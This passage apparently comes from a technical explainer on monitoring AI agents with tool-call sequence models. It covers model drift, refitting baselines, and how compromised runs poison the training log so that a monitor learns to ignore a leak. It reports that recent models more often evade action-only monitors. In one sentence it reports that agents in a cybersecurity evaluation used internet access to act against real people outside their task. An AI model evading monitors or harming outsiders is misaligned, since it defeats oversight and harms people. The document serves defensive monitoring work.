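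*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found changes on a smaller scale. Different versions of Anthropic's Claude responded differently to the same coding prompts, and some added explanations when asked only for code. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests a change in the provider's infrastructure as the cause, though random variation between outputs could also explain the difference.

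None of these measurements concerns the order of tool calls, so they show that agents' language models drift without showing how quickly a state machine goes out of date. To find out, a developer can run a fixed set of tasks before and after each update. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t of the system gives for request x, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. D is the share of requests whose outcome changes. For a sequence monitor, the outcome could be whether the monitor flags the run.

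D is above zero even without an update if the system's answers vary. In a comparison of early GPT models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases when they asked again. At 7%, a developer who tests 200 requests should expect about 14 changed outcomes from this variation alone. If 24 change after an update, the update has probably had an effect. *RADE* adds that D cannot detect a worse answer if the type of outcome stays the same, and that a change may be an improvement.

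### Refitting the model

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict procedure for when an agent's language model is replaced. The company suspends the agent, discards the baseline and recent runs, and builds a new baseline in a validation exercise before putting the agent back to work. The proposal is for a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a reference path, but the argument also applies to tool sequences. An outdated baseline can raise false alarms or, worse, give a false sense of coverage. The company can suspend the agent only if it knows the model has changed, so it still needs regular tests to detect silent updates.

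A language model can change before an agent has produced enough runs to refit the machine. At 100 tasks a day, an agent would take a week to produce the 693 runs that Cho and colleagues calculated were needed for their SWE-agent machine. It would take ten weeks to produce the 6,930 runs needed if the rarest transition occurs in only 0.1% of runs. The GPT-4o result above changed in about a month.

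A monitor can also adapt gradually. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares the prompts an agent receives with stored examples of good and bad patterns. Users mark each alarm as true or false, and the system uses these labels to propose a new set of examples. Before adopting the new set, it runs the same evaluation on both sets.

The evaluation uses 100 synthetic prompts, only 50 of which contain a deviation. Each missed deviation lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a gradual decline. Users also label only the alarms that the monitor raises, so their feedback can identify false alarms but not harmful runs that the monitor missed.

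Stated rules need less maintenance when only the language model changes. The office rule against sending after reading a secret remains correct whichever model the assistant uses, as long as the tools and the meaning of "secret" stay the same.

### Learning from compromised runs

A learned model treats everything in its training runs as normal, including any attack they contain. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by exercising programs with artificial tasks and by recording them in a live environment. Artificial tasks let researchers control what goes into the model, but they may leave out legitimate uses. Live recording captures more of these uses, but if an intrusion happened during the recording period, it would enter the model and the monitor would ignore the same intrusion later.

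Deleting rare transitions gives little protection against harmful behaviour in the log. Cho and colleagues drop most transitions that occur exactly once, so a harmful transition that occurs twice will usually stay. Suppose a particular compromise affects one run in 1,000 and adds a new transition. The chance that this transition occurs at least twice is about 15% in a log of 693 runs and above 99% in a log of 6,930. A developer who collects more data to cover rare legitimate behaviour will therefore also collect more rare harmful behaviour, and frequency alone cannot separate the two.

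Graded scores weaken in the same way. In the earlier example, `send` never occurred in 95 steps from the state after a secret read, so add-one smoothing gave it a probability of 1%, or a surprise of 6.6 bits. If ten compromised runs with a `send` from that state enter the log, the probability rises to 11/110, or 10%, and the surprise halves to 3.3 bits. Automatic refitting carries this risk at every update, especially if the system adds every run that raised no alarm to the log.

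One precaution is to check the training runs against the stated rules before learning from them. Another is to have a person review each transition that an update adds, which is feasible for a machine as small as the 51-transition SWE-agent one. The review works only if the states separate harmful runs from harmless ones. In the last-activity machine built from runs A and B, the leak adds no transition, so a reviewer would see nothing new. In the fact-based machine, the reviewer would see a new `send` after a secret read.

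### What to combine with a sequence model

Researchers have found that system-call models can miss harmful sequences that resemble normal ones. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models more often evaded a monitor with access only to their actions. A normal-looking sequence is therefore weak evidence that a run is harmless, and a defence needs information beyond the order of calls.

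The arguments of each call are one source of such information. An analysis by Giffin and colleagues recovered 32% to 69% more arguments from program code than earlier techniques, which let a monitor check more of each call. Mutz, Robertson and colleagues (2007) combined arguments with the context in which a program makes a call. Their monitor could detect attacks that modify data, which a monitor that checks only call sequences cannot. A monitor for an agent might similarly compare an email's recipient or a file's path with the values the task requires. Structured fields like these are much easier to check than the text of a message.

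The origin of an argument also matters, as it did for the payees in the banking replay by Kekatos and colleagues. Recording where each value came from lets a monitor apply different rules to trusted and untrusted values, as long as untrusted text cannot alter the record.

Permissions enforced outside the agent limit the damage it can do, whether or not a run looks normal. If the office assistant's account cannot open secret files, no sequence of tool calls can read them through that account. A mail server can also block messages to outside recipients, even when the monitor has mislabelled a call or was trained on a compromised log. These limits need no training runs, but someone has to review them when the agent gets new tools or duties.

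The UK AI Security Institute combined monitoring with such limits after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations used their internet access to act against real people outside the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the measures the institute put in place before resuming most of the work: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs its evaluations.

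An agent's permissions must be broad enough for its job. An assistant that sends reports to clients needs access to outside addresses, and it may need confidential files to write those reports. The monitor still has to check which client receives which file.
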